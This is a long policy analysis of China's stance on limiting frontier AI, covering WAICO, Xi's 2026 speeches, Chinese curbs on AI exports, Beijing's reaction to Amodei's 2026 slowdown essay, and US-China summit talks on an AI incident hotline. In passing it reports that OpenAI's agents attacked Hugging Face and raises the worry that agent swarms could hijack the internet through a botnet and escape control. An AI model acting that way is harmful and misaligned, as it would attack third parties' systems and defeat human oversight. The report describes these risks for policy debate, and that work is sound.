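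The United States had long argued that meaningful reform of the WTO was impossible until China and other large economies gave up special and differential treatment (SDT). After months of dispute over American tariffs, China announced that it would no longer seek this treatment (TVB News, *China says it will no longer seek SDT benefits*, 2025). Beijing met part of an American demand, but it announced the decision as its own, at a meeting on development that it was hosting. It also gave up little, because the decision did not affect provisions in existing agreements and WTO members rarely conclude new ones.

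China's developing-country identity matters more to Beijing than that benefit did. It supports China's refusal to be required to provide climate finance, keeps China in negotiating groups with India and Brazil, and helps it speak for the developing countries that have joined WAICO. Beijing could therefore keep invoking development rights even after accepting a limit on AI.

### What an AI limit would have to offer

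China found limits on emissions easier to accept once they favoured industries it led. A limit on burning coal creates demand for solar panels, and China makes most of them. It is unclear what limit on AI would similarly help an industry China leads. A ban on training more capable models, for example, would not create demand for another product that Chinese companies make best.

A ceiling on capability may come closest to suiting Chinese developers. If no company could sell a much better model than its rivals, more customers would choose on price, and Chinese models are often cheaper. A cap on the compute used to train each model might also suit Chinese developers, who have had to work with fewer chips. But neither measure would reduce the American lead in total compute. And if governments also restricted open-weight models because nobody can recall a dangerous one after release, they would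 hurt China in the part of the market where it is strongest.

China's experience with self-set targets is also hard to apply to AI. If China misses its climate target, Americans suffer slightly more warming along with everyone else, whereas secret cheating on an AI limit could decide which country leads in AI. Beijing would probably readily accept a system of national AI pledges, for the same reasons it accepted the Paris Agreement, but Washington would want a way to check that they were kept.

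Emissions are also much easier to check from outside than AI training runs, which leave no comparable evidence. Myllyvirta estimates China's emissions every quarter from official figures and commercial data, without entering any power plants. Outsiders can follow fuel use, electricity generation and car sales, and a government would find it hard to falsify all of them consistently.

If China's position on AI changes as its position on climate did, it might begin with promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing safety tests or reporting accidents, under rules each government sets for itself. Even if the change were real, Chinese officials might still complain of containment. They could stop objecting to limits on training and start objecting to American bans on Chinese models, much as their climate complaints shifted from emissions limits to tariffs on electric cars.

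## Whether leading developing countries ties China to the framing

In climate negotiations China accepted limits while continuing to call itself a developing country. It has relied on that identity much more in AI. In July 2025 it published a plan that promises poorer countries better access to AI, and a year later it founded an international organisation, WAICO, and recruited mainly developing countries to join. As their leader, China could keep denouncing barriers to AI on behalf of members that still faced them, even after overcoming them itself. It could also use the organisation to propose limits that it had written.

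### How the language changed between 2023 and 2025

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Xinhua's English text of the plan, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The table compares the plan with Xi's 2023 Initiative on the subjects that matter most for restraint.

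| Subject | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI | Faster construction of infrastructure and wider use of AI, with support for the Global South |
| Barriers | Opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Asks countries to reduce and remove technical barriers |
| Open source | Encourages countries to make AI technology open source | Wants "non-sensitive" technical resources to flow openly |
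| Risk | Testing by level of risk, and AI always under human control | Prompt risk assessment, management by tiers, and sharing of information on threats |
| United Nations | Discussion of an international institution to govern AI | The UN as the main channel, with a scientific panel and a global dialogue |

Nothing in the development clauses would slow a frontier developer. China wants countries to experiment boldly, build data centres and networks faster, and spread AI through their industries. On risk, it adds emergency response and better ways to trace AI services to make them harder to misuse. But it sets no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop, and it set none in 2023.

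In the capacity-building clauses, China suggests joint laboratories, training, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety evaluations. Of these, the platforms could help with restraint, because any limit based on what a model can do needs tests that both sides accept. But China offers them as help for developing countries, few of which have advanced models to test.

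The two UN bodies that China supported, a panel that assesses the science and a dialogue where governments discuss policy, now exist. The panel has 40 experts, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao, 2026). With these roles, neither body can limit anyone's models, and both are less ambitious than the governing institution that China was willing to discuss in 2023.

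Under the change on open source, a government that decides for itself which technology is sensitive can withhold its best model from other countries and still claim to follow the plan.

The containment language shrank much more visibly. The plan drops the attack on exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures and keeps only the mild request about technical barriers. But China still used the stronger language elsewhere. On the day China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned the conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In November 2025, China submitted the 2023 Initiative, rather than the newer plan, as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology (China, 2025). Similarly, in July 2024 China had used gentle language in a UN resolution and sharp language at a press conference on the same day. A document meant to win support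 from many governments probably does better without an attack on the United States.

The complaint is also expanding to cover harm to other countries. Yao's team argues that export controls and technology alliances may narrow the choices of small and medium-sized countries and make cross-border cooperation more expensive. If China complains on behalf of Tanzania or Malaysia, the complaint still applies after a Chinese model tops a benchmark.

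### What WAICO can do

China proposed WAICO the day it released the Action Plan. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026, China was stepping up its preparations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

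Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Chatham House counts all 29, including Russia, as part of the Global South. It also reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly with other Global South countries.

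Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the world's countries.

On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily. China was the first member to ratify it. Xinhua reported that at a briefing three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation.

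The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Its official purpose, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), is to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement also covers WAICO's structure, decision procedures and membership rules. The July announcements from the ministry and Xinhua give no budget and do not explain how members will share the costs. China will probably pay a large part because it is the host and by far the richest member.

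On 19 July Xinhua described WAICO's three priorities. The organisation will help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source systems together. It will also support the United Nations and its development goals. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong, also lists harmonising technical standards and mentions safe, ethical and trustworthy AI as an aim.

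None of these tasks gives WAICO authority over frontier risk. It could write a safety standard, but its announced functions do not include inspecting a data centre, investigating an accident or stopping a training run. Xinhua also reported that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints or restrictions on any country's AI development, a reassurance Beijing evidently thought potential members would want. That wording still allows necessary restrictions, which nobody has yet defined.

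WAICO's membership would make it even harder to use the organization for restraint. China is the only member that builds frontier models, so a WAICO cap on the compute used to train a model would limit Chinese companies but not American ones. Chinese officials object to this kind of unequal limit. A WAICO proposal could therefore work only as an offer to the United States, with the limit taking effect once Washington also accepted it.

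WAICO also shows that China's preference for the United Nations has exceptions. According to Yao's team, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes China, Brazil and Russia, have rejected duplication in AI governance and want the UN to remain at its centre. China then founded WAICO as a separate organisation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did not seem to object. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative.

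### Xi's speech of 17 July

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. In the official English version of his speech (Xi, 2026, *Full text*), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

In *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January, Xi had told a Politburo study session about similar risks from future technologies in general. Arcesati is unsure whether Xi shares Western researchers' worry that AI could develop goals of its own. "Control" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology.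 But Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models as well as about the people who use them.

The complaint about the United States comes right after the passage on human control. Xi wanted countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'. He also said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He did not name the United States, but PBS described the speech as a rebuke to Washington for its curbs on sharing technology.

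Xi did not use the harsher phrases of 2023 in the speech, perhaps because he was hosting foreign guests. Other parts of the system still used the old vocabulary that autumn, for example in TC260's framework and Qing Yuan's article.

Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI" in a passage about helping the Global South catch up. The injustice would be poorer countries missing the AI revolution, as many of them missed earlier ones. Xi did not apply the phrase to limits on frontier models, but an opponent of a freeze could easily apply it to one, because a freeze would keep the countries that already have powerful AI ahead of everyone else.

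Xi's practical offers were modest. China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main association of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year. Xi also promised cooperation centres with six regional organisations, including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China could keep all these promises under a freeze, since none of them requires a better model than those already available.

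Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group directly links Xi's tone to China's rank in AI. Lu argues that when Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate how companies used them. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Lu says, China needs to address other countries' fears if it wants to lead credibly and win customers.

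The timing supports Lu only partly, because Chinese regulators were already writing about loss of control in 2024. In 2026, Xi said something similar in public. China's progress may explain that change, but so may the spread of AI agents or the Mythos affair that spring. Lu also leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic and whether any action will follow.

### Whether the coalition raises the price of a limit

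China has promised its partners access to AI, so agreeing to slow AI development would hurt it politically. Guterres told the Shanghai audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The most plausible freeze is one that China and the United States would negotiate without China's fellow WAICO members. Some of those members would see it as an agreement by the two leading countries to stay ahead. China would find such an agreement awkward to sign because it has taught them to recognise agreements of that kind.

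Leading developing countries could instead make China more willing to accept limits on AI. China complains that others write the rules, and WAICO gives it a forum in which to write them. Mukherjee's theory that rising powers support institutions that treat them as equals suggests that China would accept a limit more readily if it had helped to draft it. Other governments have also given safety less prominence, which leaves China an opening to take it up. Yao's team notes that the summits in Paris and India moved from safety towards innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes. The team wants China and others to set aside their differences on development but to draw "clear red lines" on security.

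The freeze model from earlier can include both effects. The country that was four months behind and expected to narrow its lag to two months gained 4 from a freeze, but it would refuse if its partners' anger harmed it by more than 4. The country that stood to forgo ten months of catching up lost 4 from a freeze, but it would accept if writing the agreement brought it prestige worth 5. The coalition can therefore change China's decision in either direction, but only when the other gains and losses from a freeze are fairly close.

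Leading WAICO should make China more reluctant to restrict the distribution of AI than to restrict frontier training. Most WAICO members could not afford to train a frontier model. Brazil, one of the more ambitious members, plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years, which has to cover much more than training a single model. A cap on the largest training runs would affect these countries little at first, although they would later miss out on the better free models that Chinese companies might otherwise have released. Restrictions on chips or open-weight models would hurt them immediately. In Malaysia, a WAICO founder, the company Skyvast Cloud already runs DeepSeek's open-source models on Chinese chips, and a national laboratory has adapted models from Zhipu.

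Developing countries sometimes push China toward limits. Some did so in the nuclear talks of 1995 and at the Copenhagen climate summit because they felt endangered themselves. If an AI agent shut down a power grid in Jakarta or Nairobi, WAICO's members might start asking China for limits on AI.

So far China has used WAICO to promise access to AI. The foreign ministry said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. A commentary in the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, presented China's quick ratification as a response to slow, fragmented governance in which developing countries have too little say. A Xinhua commentary on the Party journal's website said WAICO's aim was to help those countries speed up their AI development. An organisation founded for that purpose could later propose a slowdown, but it would have to explain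 the change to its members.

Even then, a proposal from WAICO might not put much pressure on Washington. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than those of earlier Chinese technology bodies, which mostly achieved little. But Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before concluding that WAICO is gaining support, and the countries that joined at the end of July are hardly that. WAICO also has no AI power besides China whose example could shame the United States, as the other nuclear powers' example shamed China in the test ban talks.

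### The barriers China is building itself

In 2026 China also restricted, or considered restricting, what foreigners could get from its own AI industry. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. Its unnamed sources said government agencies had already begun applying the rule to people the agencies considered strategically important.

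In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. The limits could cover closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security crime and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

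A panel of Chinese legal scholars had proposed one way such a system might work. Developers of basic tools would only have to file some information with the government, stronger models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay inside China. According to TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, officials had decided nothing, had no timetable, and might apply any curbs only to future models.

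In Shanghai ten days after that report, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. In mid-August, Chatham House still described limits on foreign downloads as a possibility.

Beijing went further in the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its founders started it in China and later moved it to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, and in 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal.

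| Measure | Status in 2026 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for foreign travel by top AI staff | In use, according to unnamed sources | People and their knowledge |
| Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Government order | Ownership of a company |
| Limits on foreign access to top models | Under discussion in July and August | Who may use or download a model |
| National security penalties for leaks, and limits on investors | Under discussion in July | Secrets and funding |
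| Three tiers, with the most sensitive models kept in China | Proposal by legal scholars | Release abroad |

All these measures protect something China considers valuable, but none would stop a Chinese company from training a more powerful model or selling it to Chinese customers. Manus is an especially clear case, because it built its agents on other companies' models. Blocking its sale kept a successful business from coming under American ownership but did not affect how powerful the next frontier model would be.

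A ban on publishing a model's weights abroad would still count as restraint in a broad sense, because it would limit release. It could also make the world somewhat safer by keeping the weights from foreign criminals. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Beijing is worried about dangerous models or about losing valuable know-how.

The design of the rules would help show whether officials mainly fear the technology or mainly want to protect an asset. Officials who feared it would test what a model could do and keep a dangerous one from Chinese users as well, while those protecting an asset would restrict the best models, dangerous or not, and only for foreigners. The scholars' most restrictive tier would allow use inside China, so it looks more like protection of an asset. Schaefer expects a different kind of rule, with more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese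 companies may publish. Such rules would be much better evidence of restraint if they also applied to the domestic market.

Some of the curbs could make restraint harder. Closed models are easier to charge for, and the extra revenue could pay for larger training runs. Travel approval requirements may keep Chinese researchers from meeting the foreign colleagues they would need to work with on shared tests and verification methods. However, tighter security would help a future agreement. A limit on training means little if others can steal or download a model that exceeds it, so both countries would need to guard their weights.

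Export curbs would also damage China's standing among the countries it wants to lead. Chatham House reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads and warns that restrictions would make Chinese AI less popular abroad. Malaysia's developers would have reason to ask how a Chinese ban differed from an American one. Beijing might answer that it was only responding to Washington, or it might exempt WAICO's members. An exemption would keep the members supplied but turn the organisation into the kind of exclusive group China says it opposes.

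## How Beijing answered the slowdown calls and summits of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies called for slower frontier development, when Chinese models were much closer to the frontier than in 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar calls that weekend. China's foreign ministry replied on Monday, and Xi was in Washington before the end of the month. This episode is the closest there is to a direct test of whether China becomes less inclined to call AI restraint containment as it catches up.

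### A slowdown paid for with chip controls

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

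Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, rather than stop training models. He thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. They could learn a great deal from current models, so he thought an extra year or two would be valuable.

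The plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step already depends on China. In a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allowed. If they slowed down more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and then run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, or put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

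To protect the American lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also wanted Washington to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures to widen that lead significantly over the next three to five years.

Tighter controls would make up for the lead that American companies lose in a slowdown. As a hypothetical example, suppose that American companies are 8 months ahead, and that over the next 18 months they make only as much progress as they would normally make in 12. If Chinese companies made a full 18 months' worth of progress in that time, the American lead would shrink to 2 months. If tighter controls cut Chinese progress to 8 months' worth, the lead would instead grow to 12 months.

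| Policy over 18 months | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Slowdown only | 12 | 18 | 2 |
| Slowdown and tighter controls | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Tighter controls only | 18 | 8 | 18 |

A slowdown alone would shorten the United States' lead by 6 months, so a Chinese official who cared only about rank should welcome it. If the United States also tightened controls, it would slow down and still end up further ahead than it began. If both countries then agreed to slow down equally, they would preserve a US lead of 12 months instead of 8.

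Amodei's reasoning is coherent, and he was open about it. Anyone who fears both runaway AI and Chinese military power will want a long delay, and a bigger lead over China allows a longer one. But he also wrote that the measures would "slow China's progress", so critics were right to call that part of the plan containment.

He seems to have expected little from the third step. In a CBS interview he called his position on China hawkish, and he thought the only likely agreement was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Shultz.

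*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this gets the priorities wrong. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which works on plans for slowing AI, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. If that is right, chip controls cannot provide enough time, and Washington needs Beijing's consent. China would then have much more bargaining power than Amodei's plan assumes.

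### Who objected to what

The most authoritative Chinese answer was also the mildest. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. He also called on all sides to develop AI together, openly and for everyone's benefit.

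"Fearmongering" could mean spreading fear of AI or spreading fear of China. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) does not make clear which was meant, because it introduces the remark by mentioning both the calls to slow down and Amodei's warning about a Chinese advantage. Western observers mostly took the remark as a refusal to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, and Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, both say that Beijing rejected slowing down. They are probably right about the ministry's attitude, but in the remarks that Xinhua and the Associated Press published, Guo did not say that slowing down would be a mistake.

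State media were much blunter. In an editorial the day before Guo spoke, the Global Times said the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a Cold War playbook for AI. The newspaper's reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay.

The Global Times also interviewed three experts, whose comments appear in a reprint by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping Chinese companies away from American technology, because Chinese open-source models compete with its closed ones on cost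 and performance.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, complained instead that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. According to Stan, he added that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

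A few days later Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, told Qi that talk of a slowdown gave American companies a face-saving excuse, because their huge investments had not yet produced an overwhelming advantage.

The table matches these answers with the objections that Chinese speakers have raised since 2023.

| Speaker | Standing | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry spokesman | China must have a part in governance; confrontation prevents this |
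| Global Times editorial | State newspaper | The limits would fall on China |
| Xiang Ligang | Commentator | The limits would fall on China |
| Xiao Qian | University scholar | The limits would fall on China and protect a competitor |
| Liu Shaoshan | Institute researcher | Companies exaggerate the danger |
| Li Yong | Trade association researcher | The companies' safety argument is a pretext |

None of these speakers repeated Zhou Hongyi's 2023 argument that a country endangers itself when it stops developing. They complained mainly about unequal limits, which hardly came up in Chinese reactions to the 2023 letter. The Global Times chose its own experts, so the table shows which arguments state media wanted to publish but is a poor guide to how many Chinese specialists hold each view.

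Cynicism about Amodei's motives is also common in the United States. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's essay made the case for ending open source and concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic, and The Atlantic expected some readers to take it for marketing. The Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted both.

### Why September was a poor test

Amodei proposed restraint and containment together, so Beijing could have been rejecting either. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing had an obvious question: if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

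The best-known Chinese critics of the 2023 pause letter did not call it containment, even though China was then far behind and the softening view would expect the charge to be loudest. The letter asked every laboratory to stop and did not mention chip controls. In 2026 China was much closer, but the proposal came with chip controls, and almost everyone whom the state press quoted called it containment. The charge seems to track chip controls more closely than the gap between the two countries, though two cases cannot prove much and relations had also changed in other ways.

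Earlier in 2026, according to Fudan University, Anthropic had also proposed that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause in frontier training, under strict limitations, to gain time for safety work. Commentators at Fudan raised practical questions about equal conditions and verification. Although they were suspicious of Anthropic, and a university centre has more freedom than a ministry, they treated a pause as something that two governments might negotiate.

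By then Chinese readers had good reason to suspect Anthropic. Its paper *2028* (2026), published in May, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei's essay also appeared days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed that accusation as groundless and said Washington was pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry. Any Chinese answer to the slowdown plan is therefore hard to separate from the argument already under way.

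Amodei also had nothing to offer Beijing. Only the American government could bind American companies or relax chip controls, and it did not want a slowdown. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. President Trump played down the calls for action and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that a moratorium would give up America's competitive edge over China.

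Beijing therefore lost nothing by rejecting the plan, and accepting it would have achieved nothing. Chinese officials would have had to endorse an essay by a private executive who wanted to hold their country back, while his own president refused to act on it.

The American refusals also made the charge of containment easier to defend and harder to disprove. Qi reported the view that executives who wanted to slow down and officials who refused were both trying to contain China. Almost all of the Americans cited competition with China as a reason, which gave the charge some support. But if calling for a pause and opposing one are both containment, no American position on a pause could be evidence against the charge.

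American commentators identified a danger in the plan that the Chinese press mostly missed. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act was running out. It cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. On this argument, controls that gave safety researchers more time could also make war more likely. Chinese officials who feared falling permanently behind would have a reason to resist the plan, largely regardless of how their models currently ranked.

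Even without the chip controls, September would not have shown how Beijing responds to calls for a slowdown once China has caught up, because Chinese models were still behind. Official alarm about AI was also rising. Chen Yixin's article on six AI risks came out the same weekend, although, as Martin notes, Chen did not allege that anyone had used the American models he named against China. If Beijing had welcomed the slowdown, fear of AI would have been as good an explanation as China's progress.

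### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Xi and Trump's three meetings in 2026 are better evidence than the reaction to an essay, because the two governments could make commitments at them.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue | Chinese state media and American observers |
| Washington, September | A channel for reporting AI incidents | The White House, and a Chinese state media account |
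| Shenzhen, 19 November | Joint guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | American officials |

The AI dialogue that the two presidents agreed to in Beijing in May was slow to start. In September the Center for American Progress reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation to talks that would follow up the summit and prepare for Xi's visit. It also mentioned a contradictory report that the talks would not take place, so outsiders could not be sure a meeting was scheduled. Bessent was also saying publicly that a pause was impossible.

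Expectations for the Washington meeting were mixed. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the planned date, said that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda. The presidents did not agree to slow anything down, but they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed these steps in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

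If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese platform, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate US attack. A quick message over such a channel could explain that the company had lost control of its system and help China stop it. Both countries need this protection, whichever is ahead. But a hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and it does not prevent either country from training the model that causes the next incident.

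The two sides agreed on the hotline's purpose but not on what it should lead to. The White House presented it as an achievement of Trump's diplomacy. The state-affiliated account Yuyuantantian, in its "low-hanging fruit" article of 1 October, described an incident channel as a first step and asked who would write later rules.

The leaders' public positions were further apart in Shenzhen, where Xi urged countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. American officials still reported joint guardrails and an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions.

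These accounts can all be true, since a president can reject rules written by an international body and still make a private bargain with one rival. But Xi spoke of human control over AI in general, which had been part of China's official language since the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. American officials described something narrower, about military decisions. Even that had a precedent, since Xi and President Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

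"Guardrails" could mean a ban on certain training runs, a rule about autonomous weapons or a promise to keep talking. A requirement for human involvement in military decisions is clearer, but it limits how armies use AI without limiting how capable developers can make it. It also fits China's long-standing preference in nuclear diplomacy for rules on use over limits on the number of weapons.

While Trump opposed global rules, Xi could call for coordination in Shenzhen with little risk that anyone would ask Chinese companies to slow down. China was in a similar position in 1963, when it proposed that every country abolish nuclear weapons but had none itself. The comparison is slightly unfair, because China now has a large AI industry that a real agreement would burden. But if Washington had been ready to take up Xi's appeal, it would be much better evidence that China is willing to accept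 restraint.

The timing was also awkward, because the American licensing rule on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the meeting. Washington was thus tightening one of the controls that Amodei had recommended in September, but without the slowdown he wanted alongside it. In the hypothetical table above, this policy leaves the United States furthest ahead.

The future of US limits on chips and compute was still open in early December. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of those limits, with a middle path more likely than either. If Washington did start trading chips for concessions, Chinese negotiators would have to decide whether to offer limits on AI in return.

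### Talks without an offer of limits

The clearest change in 2026 was that China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while most of the US chip controls were still in force. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had reportedly insisted on relief from those controls first. Washington had allowed some chip sales in the meantime, which may have helped.

The stated condition for serious talks also changed. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian set the condition that American AI companies face the same rules as Chinese ones, which Washington could meet without selling any chips. Washington soon moved a little in that direction. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by American companies, recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators, according to Amodei. Voluntary commitments are weaker than the mandatory registration Chinese companies face,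 so Beijing could still say its condition had not been met.

Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss shared dangers, but they have not yet publicly shown a willingness to discuss shared limits on frontier development. None of the Chinese statements from that autumn offered to cap a training run or hold back a Chinese model in return for American restraint. Xi talked about human control, and the Party journal Qiushi warned of a threat to human survival three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but neither named a limit that China would accept.

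Still, more than the tone had changed, because a working incident channel would require each government to admit failures to the other. It could also be a step towards a ceiling. To agree on one, both governments would need to know which kinds of system cause trouble, and they would learn that from regular reports. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to the first limits on strategic weapons.

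Leicht and Singer allow for a bigger change later. Singer thinks Beijing's answer in September probably reflected geopolitics and may well shift once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. AFP's 20 September report *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* gives this some support, saying that AI agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns. Singer's forecast belongs to the danger view because it applies whether or not the Chinese model that frightens its developers is the best in the world.

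### What a cleaner test would look like

In a cleaner test, the American government would offer to accept the same limit as China for the same period, such as a six-month halt to training above a stated amount of compute, with an agreed way to check it. Washington would add no new chip controls during that time and ask China for no other concessions. Beijing could still refuse for good reasons, including the risk of admitting inspectors, but it could no longer say that the limit applied only to China.

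If Chinese officials proposed a different threshold, a shorter period or another method of inspection, they would be bargaining over restraint. A reply that offered only general support for development and cooperation, however polite, would go no further than Guo did in September. Officials might answer more honestly in private, because the developing countries that joined WAICO would also hear a public refusal.

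Lifland's proposal would be an even stronger test. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would lose part of their lead, so Beijing would find it hard to call the pause containment. The pause would also create some of the social pressure that China faced over nuclear testing in 1996. The risk is that China would use the time to catch up. If it did, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Chinese officials who knew about this fallback might see the whole plan as a threat.

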